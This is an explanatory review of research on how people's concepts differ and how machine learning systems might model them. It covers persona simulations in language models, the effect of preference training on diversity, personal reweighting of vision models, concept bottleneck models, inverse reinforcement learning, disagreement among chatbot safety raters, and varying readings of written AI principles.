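Irrelevant and shuffled sentences increased diversity more than personas did, which weakens the case that personas work by imitating people. A sentence about a lake might make a model answer "blue" both times it is asked about a word, and the colour measure would count this as a stable personal association. Murthy and colleagues suggest that demographic details probably don't explain why people's concepts differ. For example, knowing that someone is a 45-year-old nurse doesn't reveal whether she thinks of penguins as sea animals.

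### A human baseline that does not match its source

In the similarity task, the probability of more than one concept among human participants was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. These figures conflict with the Berkeley study, in which Marti and colleagues put that probability close to 1 for every word.

One possible explanation is that Murthy and colleagues used a related result, the chance that two people belong to different clusters. In the Berkeley paper, this chance is 30% to 86% for animals and 67% to 87% for politicians, so 0.43 and 0.69 are both within range. However, the figure for politicians barely fits. With one of the ten politicians at 87%, the average can be as low as 69% only if the other nine are all at 67%. The figures might also have come from a new run of the clustering model with different settings. Neither paper explains the difference.

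The answer affects how we should interpret the few models that reached the human level. If the human figure should be close to 1, those models probably fell well short of it. If 0.43 and 0.69 are instead the chance that two people differ, they can't be compared with a model's probability of having more than one cluster. The colour results and the comparisons between models don't depend on these figures.

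### The effect of preference training

Most chatbot developers use *preference training*, in which people or another AI model compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Murthy and colleagues call this "alignment", which is unrelated to representational alignment. They grouped their ten models into five pairs. Both models in a pair were built on the same underlying model, but either only one had preference training or one had more of it than the other.

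Preference training lowered the colour score by 0.495 on average and the probability of more than one concept by 0.079. Both effects were statistically significant, although Google's Gemma models didn't follow the pattern when the researchers varied the temperature. If 0.495 is in the same units as the colour score, it is only about 3% of the human score of 15.82, so preference training explains very little of the gap between models and people on this task.

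The evidence is also narrower than five pairs would suggest. Two models gave so many unusable answers in the colour task that the researchers dropped them, leaving three complete pairs. They dropped one model from the similarity task, leaving four. Only one of the original pairs tested training on human preferences, and it was incomplete in both tasks, so all the complete pairs tested training on preferences from another AI model.

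There is a theoretical reason to expect preference training to reduce diversity. Suppose a model says that a penguin is more like a chicken 60% of the time and more like a whale 40% of the time, in line with the population. Each rater prefers the answer they would give themselves, so "chicken" wins 60% of the comparisons. Standard methods reward the model for preferred answers but penalise it for moving away from its original probabilities. The strength of this penalty is a number β. In the ideal case, the odds of "chicken" go from 1.5 to

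1.5 × 1.5^(1/β).

When β is 1, the odds become 2.25 to 1, and the model outputs "chicken" 69% of the time. When β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become about 86 to 1, and it outputs "chicken" 99% of the time, even though the raters were as divided as the population. Real preference data presumably contain few questions about penguins, so any effect on this particular answer would be indirect.

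### Tests with newer models

Murthy and colleagues tested small models that are now old, and warned that larger models might behave differently. Later studies have tested simulated populations on other tasks.

Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, ran a set of psychological tests on simulated people from four models. The simulated people reproduced the human spread of answers on personality questionnaires, including one that asks how much people enjoy thinking, but not the spread in how well people reason. The researchers tested reasoning with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In three of the seven runs, some simulated people fell for tempting answers, but 49% to 85%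 still got full marks, compared with under 10% of the human sample.

A model can describe a person who dislikes thinking but fail to reason as that person would. Similarly, a persona might claim to think of penguins as sea animals but then say they are more like chickens than whales.

Even simulated people chosen to match the spread of human scores may not reproduce how human answers relate to one another. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (2025) used questionnaires about how vividly people can imagine things. The researchers divided the human total scores into ranges, selected 60 simulated people from each range (600 per model), and built networks from the answers. Networks from different human populations resembled one another in which items were central and how the items clustered, but the models did not reproduce this.

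Researchers have had more success making models' ideas varied. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pools of 990 ideas from people and from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It counted two ideas as the same if their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.80, or if a chain of such pairs linked them. By this count, 98.8% of people's ideas were unique, compared with 47.8% of the model's. Giving the model personas and having it reason step by step raised its figure to about the human level.

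The human pool was still the most diverse on a second measure, based on the overall similarity of the ideas in a pool. The two measures can disagree because the first treats any two ideas as different if their similarity is below the threshold. A pool in which every pair of ideas had a similarity of 0.79 would count as completely unique.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) also found that every pool of metaphors from simulated writers was less diverse than every pool from human writers. Raising the temperature increased the simulated pools' diversity up to a point, and so did an approach based on writers' native languages, which had also made the human pool more diverse. But the models' metaphors became less fluent as they became more varied, while the human writers' metaphors were both varied and fluent.

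These two studies measure variety, so they don't show whether a simulated person's point of view lasts. Finding out would require testing the same simulated people again, as it would with real people.

Shah and colleagues say persona-based simulation is at an early stage, with conflicting results so far. The broader claim that simulated populations vary too little has held up on several tasks with newer models, although personas with step-by-step reasoning eliminated the shortfall on one measure. The evidence for the claim about concepts comes mainly from the original small models, since none of the later studies used the penguin task or anything close to it. Those studies also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they don't show whether it still reduces conceptual diversity.

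### Many people's concepts, one answer

A language model learns from text by a great many people, and inferring what sort of person is writing helps it predict what comes next. It could therefore contain information about many people's concepts even if it nearly always gives the same answer.

Suppose there are only two kinds of people. Sixty percent are like Ana and say that a penguin is more like a chicken, and 40% are like Ben and say that it is more like a whale. An ideal predictor would calculate

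P(answer | text) = Σ P(kind | text) × P(answer | kind),

adding up over the two kinds of people. With no information about the writer, it gives "chicken" a probability of 60%. Now suppose the writer has just grouped penguins with seals, which people like Ben do 90% of the time and people like Ana do 20% of the time. The probability that the writer is like Ben rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, and "whale" becomes the better prediction.

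If this model always gives its most likely answer, everyone who asks about penguins without giving any other information will get the answer "chicken". The model then works as a single mapping and is wrong for four people in ten, although it contains what it needs to answer all of them correctly. To correct its answers to Ben, its builders would only have to give it enough information to identify him as that kind of user, whereas a model that had never learned his concept would need new training.

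The results from Murthy and colleagues can't distinguish these two cases. The researchers asked each question in a separate prompt, so the model had no record of its earlier answers. Without a persona, even an ideal predictor would answer one question as Ana and the next as Ben. The simulated people would then have no consistent view, and the clustering model would tend to put them in one cluster. Human participants don't have this problem, because they bring the same memories and habits to every question. Only the prompt text before the question could keep a simulated person consistent, and a few demographic details may not have been enough.

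A better test would give the model some of a real person's similarity judgments and ask it to predict the rest. If it predicted Ben's remaining judgments better from his own than from Ana's, it would have learned something about how people like Ben think of penguins. If Ben's judgments helped no more than Ana's, the model would either lack his concept or be unable to recognise it from those judgments.

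## Models fitted to one person's judgments

In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted a vision model to some of a person's judgments about photographs and tested it on the rest. They used data from eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs in a brain scanner. In a separate 45-minute task, each person arranged the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones closer together. The distances between the photographs gave a similarity for each of the 4,950 pairs.

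### Reweighting a general model

The researchers started from DreamSim, a vision model that its developers had already tuned to the pooled similarity judgments of many people. DreamSim turns each image into an embedding of 1,792 numbers, called features. Chong and colleagues left DreamSim unchanged and gave each person a weight for every feature. For person *k*, the similarity of images *i* and *j* is

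*S*ₖ(*i*, *j*) = cos(*w*ₖ ⊙ *e*ᵢ, *w*ₖ ⊙ *e*ⱼ),

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are the two embeddings, *w*ₖ is the person's list of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number.

Suppose there are only two features, body and habitat, and the chicken is at (1, 0), the penguin at (1, 1) and the whale at (0, 1). With equal weights, the penguin has a similarity of 0.71 to both the chicken and the whale. If Ben's weights are 1 for body and 2 for habitat, the penguin moves to (1, 2) and the whale to (0, 2). The penguin's similarity to the whale rises to 0.89, and its similarity to the chicken falls to 0.45. Swapping the two weights gives Ana's view. But if none of DreamSim's features were related to habitat, no set of weights could represent Ben's view.

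With 1,792 weights per person, the model could easily fit accidents of where someone happened to put a photograph. Chong and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving the weights away from 1, the value that leaves DreamSim as it was. They standardized the predicted and actual similarities before comparing them, so the quantity they minimized is equivalent to

2(1 − *r*) + the average of (*w* − 1)² over all the weights,

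where *r* is the correlation between prediction and judgment. Moving every weight by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it raises *r* by more than 0.005.

The researchers used cross-validation to test the weights on photographs left out of the fitting. They divided the 100 photographs into five sets of 20, fitted the weights to four sets, and predicted the 190 similarities between pairs in the fifth. They did this with each set as the test set, and repeated the whole procedure with ten random divisions.

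### What personal tuning recovered

On these unseen photographs, the general model's similarities had an average correlation of 0.245 with a person's judgments. The personal versions averaged 0.314, and the correlation rose for all eight people.

Some of this gain may come from adapting DreamSim to the task rather than to the person, since DreamSim learned from a different task than arranging photographs in a circle. Fitting one set of weights to the other seven people's judgments would show how much of the gain comes from the task.

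Comparing the participants with one another gives better evidence that the weights captured something personal. Eight people form 28 pairs, and some pairs arranged the photographs more similarly than others. The personal models reproduced these differences between pairs, with a correlation of 0.766. The general model can't, because it gives everyone the same similarities.

Chong and colleagues then used both versions of DreamSim to tune models that predict a person's brain activity from a photograph. Each model had already been trained on one person's brain recordings.

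| Brain model | Match with the person's own judgments | Match with who resembles whom |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.192 | −0.026 |
| Tuned with general DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.099 |
| Tuned with personal DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.508 |

General tuning improved the match with everyone's judgments on average, but only personal tuning captured which people made similar judgments. Even before tuning, the models closely reproduced which people had similar brain responses, so a model can be specific to one person's brain without reflecting how that person's judgments differ from other people's. Tuning also made the models less accurate at predicting brain activity, by an average of 9.2% after personal tuning and 7.1% after general tuning.

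Eight people are very few for a claim about who resembles whom, because one unusual person affects seven of the 28 pairs. Each person also did the task only once. Someone who sorted by colour that day would have sorted the test photographs by colour too, so cross-validation can't show whether the weights would still fit a month later. We also can't tell how good a correlation of 0.314 is without knowing how closely people would match their own arrangements if they repeated the task. Finally, the task measured visual similarity. Someone who puts a photograph of a penguin next to one of a snowy road may be responding to the white background, which has nothing to do with what they mean by "penguin". The same reweighting could be tried on word embeddings, but Chong and colleagues didn't do this.

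### How many judgments a person must give

Earlier work on faces had used personal weights with many more people. Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, collected 638,180 odd-one-out judgments from 1,645 people, or about 390 each. They trained a model with shared dimensions, such as age and width of face, and gave each person a weight between 0 and 1 on each dimension. On 1,000 new triplets, a model that gives everyone the same answer could be right at most 65.5% of the time, by always choosing the most popular answer. The model with personal weights matched or exceeded this figure.

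Few users would answer 390 questions so that a machine could model their judgments. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reduced the number by using other people's answers. He reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters in total. His model learns from thousands of people which answers tend to go together, then summarizes a new person in four numbers estimated from a handful of their answers. Chong and colleagues, by contrast, fitted each person's 1,792 weights without using the other seven people's judgments.

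| Study and task | What each person gave | General model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues, similarity of photographs | arrangement of 80 photographs | 0.245 | 0.314 |
| Higashi, similarity of faces | 20 odd-one-out choices | 58.8% | 65.0% |
| Higashi, attractiveness of faces | 20 ratings | 0.590 | 0.622 |
| Higashi, liking for artworks | 100 ratings | 0.432 | 0.554 |

(The percentages are correct predictions, and the other figures are correlations with the person's remaining judgments.)

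The attractiveness and art ratings measure taste rather than concepts, but the face similarities are closer to the penguin task. In another of Higashi's datasets, people repeatedly arranged 20 faces by how similar the personalities looked. One part of a person's arrangements had a correlation of 0.309 with the rest, while the personal model's predictions had a correlation of 0.338. The model predicted people better than their own earlier answers did because other people's data helped it filter out noise.

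Twenty judgments aren't always enough for a personal model to beat the general one. For two sets of photographs, the personal model did better only with 100 ratings per person, and for the pleasantness of smells, Higashi detected no gain.

The number of judgments a person must make also depends on whether the weights carry over from one word to another. If every word needed its own 20 judgments, a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take 200,000 judgments, or about 278 hours at five seconds each. The Sicilian students who agreed about sports were only slightly more likely to agree about fish, so a builder can't assume that the weights carry over. Higashi's results are a little more encouraging. Among 129 students who rated art, fashion and landscapes, pairs with similar taste in one area tended to have similar taste in the others, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.46. A machine could therefore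 use similar people's answers as a first guess about someone's answers in a new area, then ask only about the words on which a misunderstanding would matter.

### Groups as a middle course

A builder could also sort people into clusters and fit one mapping to each. Suppose 1,200 people give 20 judgments each and fall into twelve clusters of 100. Each mapping can then be fitted to 2,000 judgments instead of the 20 available for one person. A machine could place a new user in a cluster with as few as four well-chosen yes-or-no questions, plus a few more to allow for careless answers. Each mapping would still be a compromise between the members of its cluster, but those members would disagree with each other less than people in the whole population do.

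Clusters can be useful even if people don't form separate groups. Suppose the right weight for habitat varies evenly across people from 0 to 1. A single mapping with a weight of 0.5 is off by 0.25 on average. Splitting the range into four equal parts, and using the middle weight of each part for the people in it, reduces the average error to about 0.06.

The disadvantage of clusters appears when people differ in several ways at once. Four levels on each of five independent features make 4⁵, or 1,024, clusters, whereas five numbers can describe a person exactly. Higashi found a continuous spread in the art ratings. Raters differed mainly in how much they preferred abstract or figurative art, and most were near the middle, with no gap between two camps. Yet 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population overall. For ratings like these, a personal model has to be able to reverse a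 preference, not just strengthen or weaken it. A model of similarity judgments wouldn't need to do this, because swapping the two ends of a scale leaves all the distances unchanged.

A few direct judgments from a person are much more informative than age or sex for assigning that person to a cluster. In four datasets, Higashi could hardly recover demographic details from the numbers that described people's judgments. For example, those numbers predicted a person's preference for male or female faces well, but they identified which of four groups, defined by sex and sexual orientation, the person belonged to only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

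### Letting people choose or correct the concepts

A machine can also let a person change its concepts directly, instead of inferring the person's weights. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates whether a bird in an image has certain named features, such as a striped chest, and then identifies the bird using only those estimates. If the model misses the stripes, the person can correct that estimate and get a new answer.

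In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) let users choose which features a model takes into account without retraining it, in effect giving each feature a weight of 0 or 1. The researchers asked 30 people to select, from a list of 28, the features relevant to identifying birds. People's selections for the same image differed by 9.6 features on average. The model was also less accurate with their selections than with random ones of the same size, partly because people preferred familiar features like shape to informative ones like the colour of the nape.

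These models personalize which features count, but every user gets the same detector for "striped chest". *Agile Modeling* and its successors instead let users train a detector for a concept of their own, such as gourmet food. According to *Modeling Collaborator* (2024), users of the earlier system had to label about 2,000 images, which took 30 minutes on average. The newer system needs 100 labelled images and a short conversation, and a language model helps label the rest.

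Asking for fewer labels doesn't necessarily reduce the work, because people may not yet know what they mean by a concept. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built a system that shows users borderline images, such as a salad with a creamy sauce for "healthy food", and revises a written definition as users decide which images fit. In 18 sessions of an hour and a half, its classifiers scored 7.5% higher on a measure that combines missed images and false alarms than classifiers based on an automatic breakdown of the concept. Users' concepts changed as they worked, so a model fitted to their first answers could have been out of date by the end of the session.

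People are often unsure whether a feature applies, even when the list of features is fixed. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to give probabilities for the features of birds, including parts hidden from view. Models trained only on definite labels handled uncertain corrections poorly. Training on uncertain labels helped, but some corrections still made the models' answers worse. Asking people to choose "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" was simpler, but the results depended heavily on which number the researchers substituted for "probably".

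More recently, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether corrections help people in practice, using two tasks and 705 people. In telling two species of sparrow apart, people were right 88% of the time if they had changed at least one feature and 79% if they hadn't. In spotting fraudulent emails, accuracy was about the same whether or not they had changed a feature (82% and 83%). The sparrows' features were easy to see, whereas features of emails such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion. Someone may correct "time pressure" according to their own idea of it, while the rest of the model still relies on the idea in its training data. This could explain the different results, but the tasks also differed in how familiar they were. In both experiments, about a third of the people who could change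 features never did.

People who adjust a model's features aren't always correcting it. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts corrected errors only about half the time, and otherwise adjusted features to see how the model would respond. A machine that treated every adjustment as evidence of a person's concepts would learn things the person didn't mean.

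### Copying a person's mistakes

A model that fits one person closely will also copy that person's mistakes. If Ben thinks spiders are insects, an accurate model of his concepts will group spiders with insects. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found a similar trade-off in concept bottleneck models. Models that responded more strongly to corrections improved more when the corrections were right and worsened more when they were wrong.

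But a machine can use someone's concepts to interpret their requests without treating those concepts as correct. If Ben asks it to remove the insects from his photo album, it should infer that he probably wants the spiders removed too. If he asks how many legs an insect has, it should still answer six. The machine needs a model of Ben's concepts for the first request and its own knowledge of animals for the second. Reweighting makes it easy to keep both, because Ben's weights are separate from the general model.

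Corrections are harder to handle, because the machine has to decide whether to accept them. Suppose a medical model gives a 20% probability that an X-ray shows a lesion, and a doctor who is right 90% of the time says it does. If their errors are independent, the probability should rise to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Accepting the correction outright would set it to 100%. But when a user says a salad with a creamy sauce isn't what they mean by "healthy food", the user is the authority, and the machine should accept the answer unless it was a slip.

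It is often unclear whether an unusual judgment reflects a different concept or a mistake. Collins and colleagues judged the accuracy of people's probabilities by comparing them with the usual labels for each species. On that measure, someone who applies the colour word "buff" more narrowly than most people can't be distinguished from someone who hasn't looked carefully. Asking again would expose careless answers, but people repeat a settled mistake as reliably as a settled concept. Keeping a personal model close to the general one limits how many mistakes it copies, but also makes it slower to learn that a person really does use a word unusually.

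## Learning people's concepts before their values

Machines often have to infer what people want from how they act, and a wrong assumption about someone's concepts can lead to the wrong conclusion. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the example of young children, who believe a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child who wants to share juice equally may fill both glasses to the same height. Someone who assumed the child understood volume would conclude that the child was favouring whoever got the wide glass. Rane and colleagues argue that builders should align a machine's concepts with people's before aligning its values.

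### Inferring goals from behaviour

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already worked out a formal version of the argument. It concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an observer watches someone act and estimates which rewards that person is pursuing. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the rewards *R*, given the observed behaviour ζ, is proportional to

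P(ζ | *R*) × P(*R*).

To calculate the first term, the standard method assumes that the person knows how the world works and plans accordingly.

In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

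As an invented example, suppose that when Alice thinks she can reach the place she prefers, she goes there 95% of the time, and when she doesn't, she goes to the other place 95% of the time. An observer watches her on three mornings in different parts of the city. On the first morning, the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant.

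| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | First morning | Other two mornings | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bakery | yes | 0.95 | 0.05² | 0.002 |
| bakery | no | 0.95 | 0.95² | 0.857 |
| fast food | yes | 0.05 | 0.95² | 0.045 |
| fast food | no | 0.05 | 0.95² | 0.045 |

A standard observer assumes that Alice knows about the buildings and compares only the first and third rows. If both preferences were equally likely to begin with, this observer is now 95% sure she prefers fast food. That conclusion is wrong even though the observer recorded every trip correctly, and each additional courtyard morning would multiply the odds in its favour by 19.

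Rane and colleagues instead have the observer infer the rewards together with *T̃*, the person's own simplified picture of where each action leads. With all four rows equally likely at the start, this observer is about 90% sure that Alice prefers the bakery. Without the first morning, the probability would be only about 33%, because her behaviour in front of a courtyard fits either preference if she doesn't know about the buildings.

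They also give an upper limit on the reward that an observer can lose by ignoring *T̃*:

γ|*R*|ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)² × the largest mismatch between *T* and *T̃*.

Here *T* describes where actions really lead, |*R*|ₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The mismatch runs from 0 to 2, and it is 2 for a door that Alice wrongly thinks is locked. With γ at 0.9, the limit on the loss is then 180 times the largest reward. But no two courses of action can differ in value by more than 20 times the largest reward, so the limit doesn't rule out any possible loss. The formula also doesn't show that a large loss occurs.

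The evidence that this can happen comes from simulations. Rane and colleagues used small mazes in which some blocks had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. When the walker used the notches, both the joint method and the standard method correctly inferred its favourite goal. In the hardest scenario, the walker ignored the notches and could reach its favourite goal in only one of three mazes. The joint method still identified the right goal, but the standard method assigned high confidence to a wrong one.

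One hundred people then watched the same walks and answered the same questions. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of them correctly identified the favourite goal, and in the hardest one 70% did. Across all four, people's answers had a correlation of 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the standard method's. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a method that was always completely certain, and wrong only in the hardest scenario, would also score 0.757. The instructions told people that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their favourite goal if it seemed accessible. So the experiment shows that people can take someone else's view of a maze into account, but not how often they do so unprompted.

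Alice's case is closer to ignorance than to a different concept, since she can share everyone else's concept of a building and still not know that a particular door is unlocked. Ben's concept of a penguin would cause a different problem. Suppose a zoo asks him to house similar animals together, and he puts the penguins with the seals. An observer who shared Ana's concept would infer that he didn't care about the instruction. But Ben knows where each of his actions leads, so his *T̃* contains no error. He and Ana differ about the goal itself, because they disagree on which animals count as similar. From his behaviour alone, an observer can't easily tell whether he has an unusual idea of similarity or doesn't care about similarity.

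This is a good reason to learn concepts first. If the machine had already collected some of Ben's similarity judgments, as the personal models in the previous section did, it would recognise that he was following the instruction.

### One person's vocabulary at a time

Rane and colleagues mostly write about the concepts that humans share. They accept that one person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, but expect the two to understand each other. They are less confident about "love" and "democracy". One of their examples of machine failure is an image classifier that learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf". Everyone would reject that concept of a wolf, so correcting it, like moving lizards away from plants, doesn't require deciding whose concepts to learn.

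Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define the task as learning representations that let a machine communicate with "a specific human stakeholder". For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a diagnosis, while the word means nothing to the patient. They also warn that the labels in existing datasets may attach a familiar name to a meaning the user doesn't share.

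In their framework, underlying factors cause what the machine observes, and the machine encodes its observations as a list of numbers. The list is *disentangled* if each number depends on only one factor, so that the number stays the same when only the other factors change. Alignment is stricter, because the numbers also have to match the vocabulary of the person who has to understand them.

Suppose the factors are an animal's weight and its kind. Ana calls an animal heavy if it weighs more than 20 kilograms, and Ben calls it heavy if it weighs more than most animals of its kind. Both call a 30-kilogram penguin heavy, but only Ana calls a whale of the same weight heavy. A number that tracks only weight therefore matches Ana's use of the word but not Ben's, which also depends on the animal's kind.

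A machine can serve both Ana and Ben by storing weight and kind separately and keeping a rule for how each person combines them. This person-specific mapping works only if the shared representation includes every factor that either person's word depends on. The machine also has to adapt its explanations to each person, since "I flagged this animal because it is heavy" could be true in Ana's sense and false in Ben's.

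Differences between people's concepts also matter for testing. Researchers often check a machine's concepts by comparing them with other people's labels. If those people all used "heavy" as Ana does, a machine could match every label and still mislead Ben whenever it used the word.

### Raters who disagree about what is unsafe

A misunderstanding about "heavy" is usually harmless, but developers use people's judgments of what is "unsafe" to decide what a chatbot may say. For most datasets of these judgments, developers have three to five people rate each item and keep only the majority's label.

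*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps each rater's answers. The smaller of its two collections has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe replies. The 123 raters, all in the United States, judged the last reply in each conversation. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

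Those percentages don't measure disagreement, because they could come from raters who all agreed that a third of the conversations were unsafe. Comparing the raters with the company's own safety experts is more informative. The experts' label differed from the raters' majority label for 34% of conversations, with the expert saying "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30%, and the reverse in 4%. Deferring to the experts would settle what the company means by "unsafe", since they write its guidelines, but not what users mean by it.

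The way the researchers combined answers may have added to the disagreement. Each rater answered 16 detailed questions, and a single "yes" made the whole conversation unsafe. A rater who mistakenly answered "yes" to one question in a hundred would label about 15% of safe conversations unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design. The raters judged each conversation only once, so nobody can check whether they disagreed with each other more than they would have disagreed with their own earlier answers.

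Smaller panels make the problem worse. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines social media posts with three raters each, points out that a two-to-one split may just mean that one rater misread the post. If all the raters shared one concept but each chose the wrong one of two labels 10% of the time, 27% of posts would still have a split vote.

### A different concept or a different tolerance

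Even persistent disagreement about what is "unsafe" can have different causes. Suppose a rater judges how harmful a reply is and calls it unsafe if the harm exceeds some limit. Two raters can then disagree because they judge harm differently or because they set different limits. The table shows the labels of three imaginary raters.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| how to build a bomb | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
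| a drug dose, with no advice to see a doctor | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| a crude joke about a religion | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| a soup recipe | safe | safe | safe |

Ana could rank the replies by harmfulness in the same order as Ben, or in the same order as Cara, and differ only in setting a lower limit. But she can't share a ranking with both, because Ben must rank the drug dose as more harmful than the joke and Cara must rank it as less harmful. Ana's labels don't show which ranking she shares, if either. Categories of sport raised the same problem, when some people accepted darts but not hiking and others did the opposite.

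Opposite rankings rule out a simple difference in tolerance, but they don't prove that people have different concepts. Cara may think the drug advice is likely to hurt someone, but that adults are entitled to take the risk. Or she may believe the dose is harmless, in which case she disagrees with Ben about medicine.

A graded scale helps a little. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same examples for the two ends of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and one about how to traffic children. Sharing these examples makes it less likely that people's ratings differ only because they use the numbers differently.

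The content of the requests explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' characteristics, such as education and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% with interactions between those characteristics included. Raters who placed more weight on authority and power, relative to universal concern for others, reacted more strongly to sexual content but less strongly to harm to children. A difference in overall tolerance would have shifted both in the same direction. These effects were small, though. The researchers told raters to use their own values when placing requests between the two examples, so a rating of 60 combines what someone thinks would happen with how much they mind.

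A better design would ask about these things separately. Researchers could first give all raters the same facts, for example that one in a thousand people who follow the advice will become ill, so that their estimates of the risk couldn't differ. They could then ask whether the reply harms anyone and whether causing offence counts as harm. Finally, they could ask whether the chatbot should give the reply, once when the user would lose nothing if it refused and once when the user urgently needs an answer. How much the user would lose should affect people's limits but not their concept of harm. Repeating all the questions a few weeks later would identify careless answers.

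Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to learn something similar from ordinary labels. They distinguish raters who misunderstood the task, raters who read an ambiguous policy differently, and raters who hold different values. They describe each text by which of 483 features it contains, such as mentions of ammunition, and fit a separate model to each rater. In one version, the model calculates

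P(unsafe) = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + Σ*w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ)),

where *x*ⱼ is 1 if feature *j* is present and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*ⱼ can't be negative, so a text counts as safe unless something in it suggests otherwise. A rater who is simply more tolerant should have a lower *b* and the same weights as others, while a rater who ranks harms differently should have different weights. The models predicted the labels of AI raters with over 80% accuracy.

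This gets closer to the cause of a disagreement, but a difference in weights could still reflect either concepts or values. The features are detected in the same way for every rater, so if Ana and Ben disagree about which remarks are insults, the model will represent one of them as caring less about insults. The amount of data is also a limit, because fitting 483 weights to the 350 labels from one DICES rater would probably produce many sets of weights that fit about equally well.

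### One written rule, several readings

Developers increasingly write down the rules they want a model to follow. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare replies, and developers use its judgments for training. Everyone can read the principles, but the result depends on how the model interprets words like "harm".

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested how far that meaning varies between models. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to agree unanimously in more than half of the conversations. Small individual differences can produce this result, since five judges who each independently depart from a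 common view only 13% of the time will fail to be unanimous half the time. But for two rules the models failed to be unanimous more than 85% of the time, compared with 94% for five judges tossing coins. One of these rules requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Some of the disagreement was about how broadly a rule applies. A rule to minimise harm could cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. All five models tended to read rules broadly, but most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxic, racist and sexist replies. Telling the models which style of interpretation to use generally made them more consistent.

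He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. One rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version requires that they not "promote or condone" either. (The paper's discussion and its list of revisions describe this change in opposite directions.) Disagreement, which they measured as entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the new rule is easier to apply to ordinary conversations. Judges could argue about whether a soup recipe opposes torture, but it plainly doesn't condone it. They could therefore agree on nearly all ordinary conversations while still having different ideas of what counts as torture. The judge in this test was also a single model, prompted to interpret the rules in twelve ways, so the test can't measure how widely people's readings vary.

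In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compared written principles with human choices. They took two datasets in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies, and asked GPT-4o which reply better followed each of 21 principles. When at least one principle favoured one reply and none favoured the other, people still chose the reply that no principle favoured 28.9% of the time in one dataset and 14.4% in the other.

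Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Some probably were careless, but others may have come from people who understood "cruelty" or "harm" differently from GPT-4o. The method treats GPT-4o's reading of each principle as the correct one, so it allows only one way of applying the words to cases. When GPT-4o chose between the replies, it went against its own reading less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two other leading chatbots of that period, went against GPT-4o's reading 7% to 16% of the time. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging a reply against even one principle can require discretion.

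People and models can also agree on what each principle means but rank the principles differently. Buyl and colleagues worked out which principles tended to take priority when they conflicted. In the first dataset, GPT-4o ordered 35% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters, and DeepSeek-V3 ordered 53% differently, about as many as would be expected from two unrelated rankings. The human ranking pools everyone's choices, so it may not match any one rater's priorities. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the general point that a principle like "avoid harm" doesn't specify how to weigh it against others in a borderline case.

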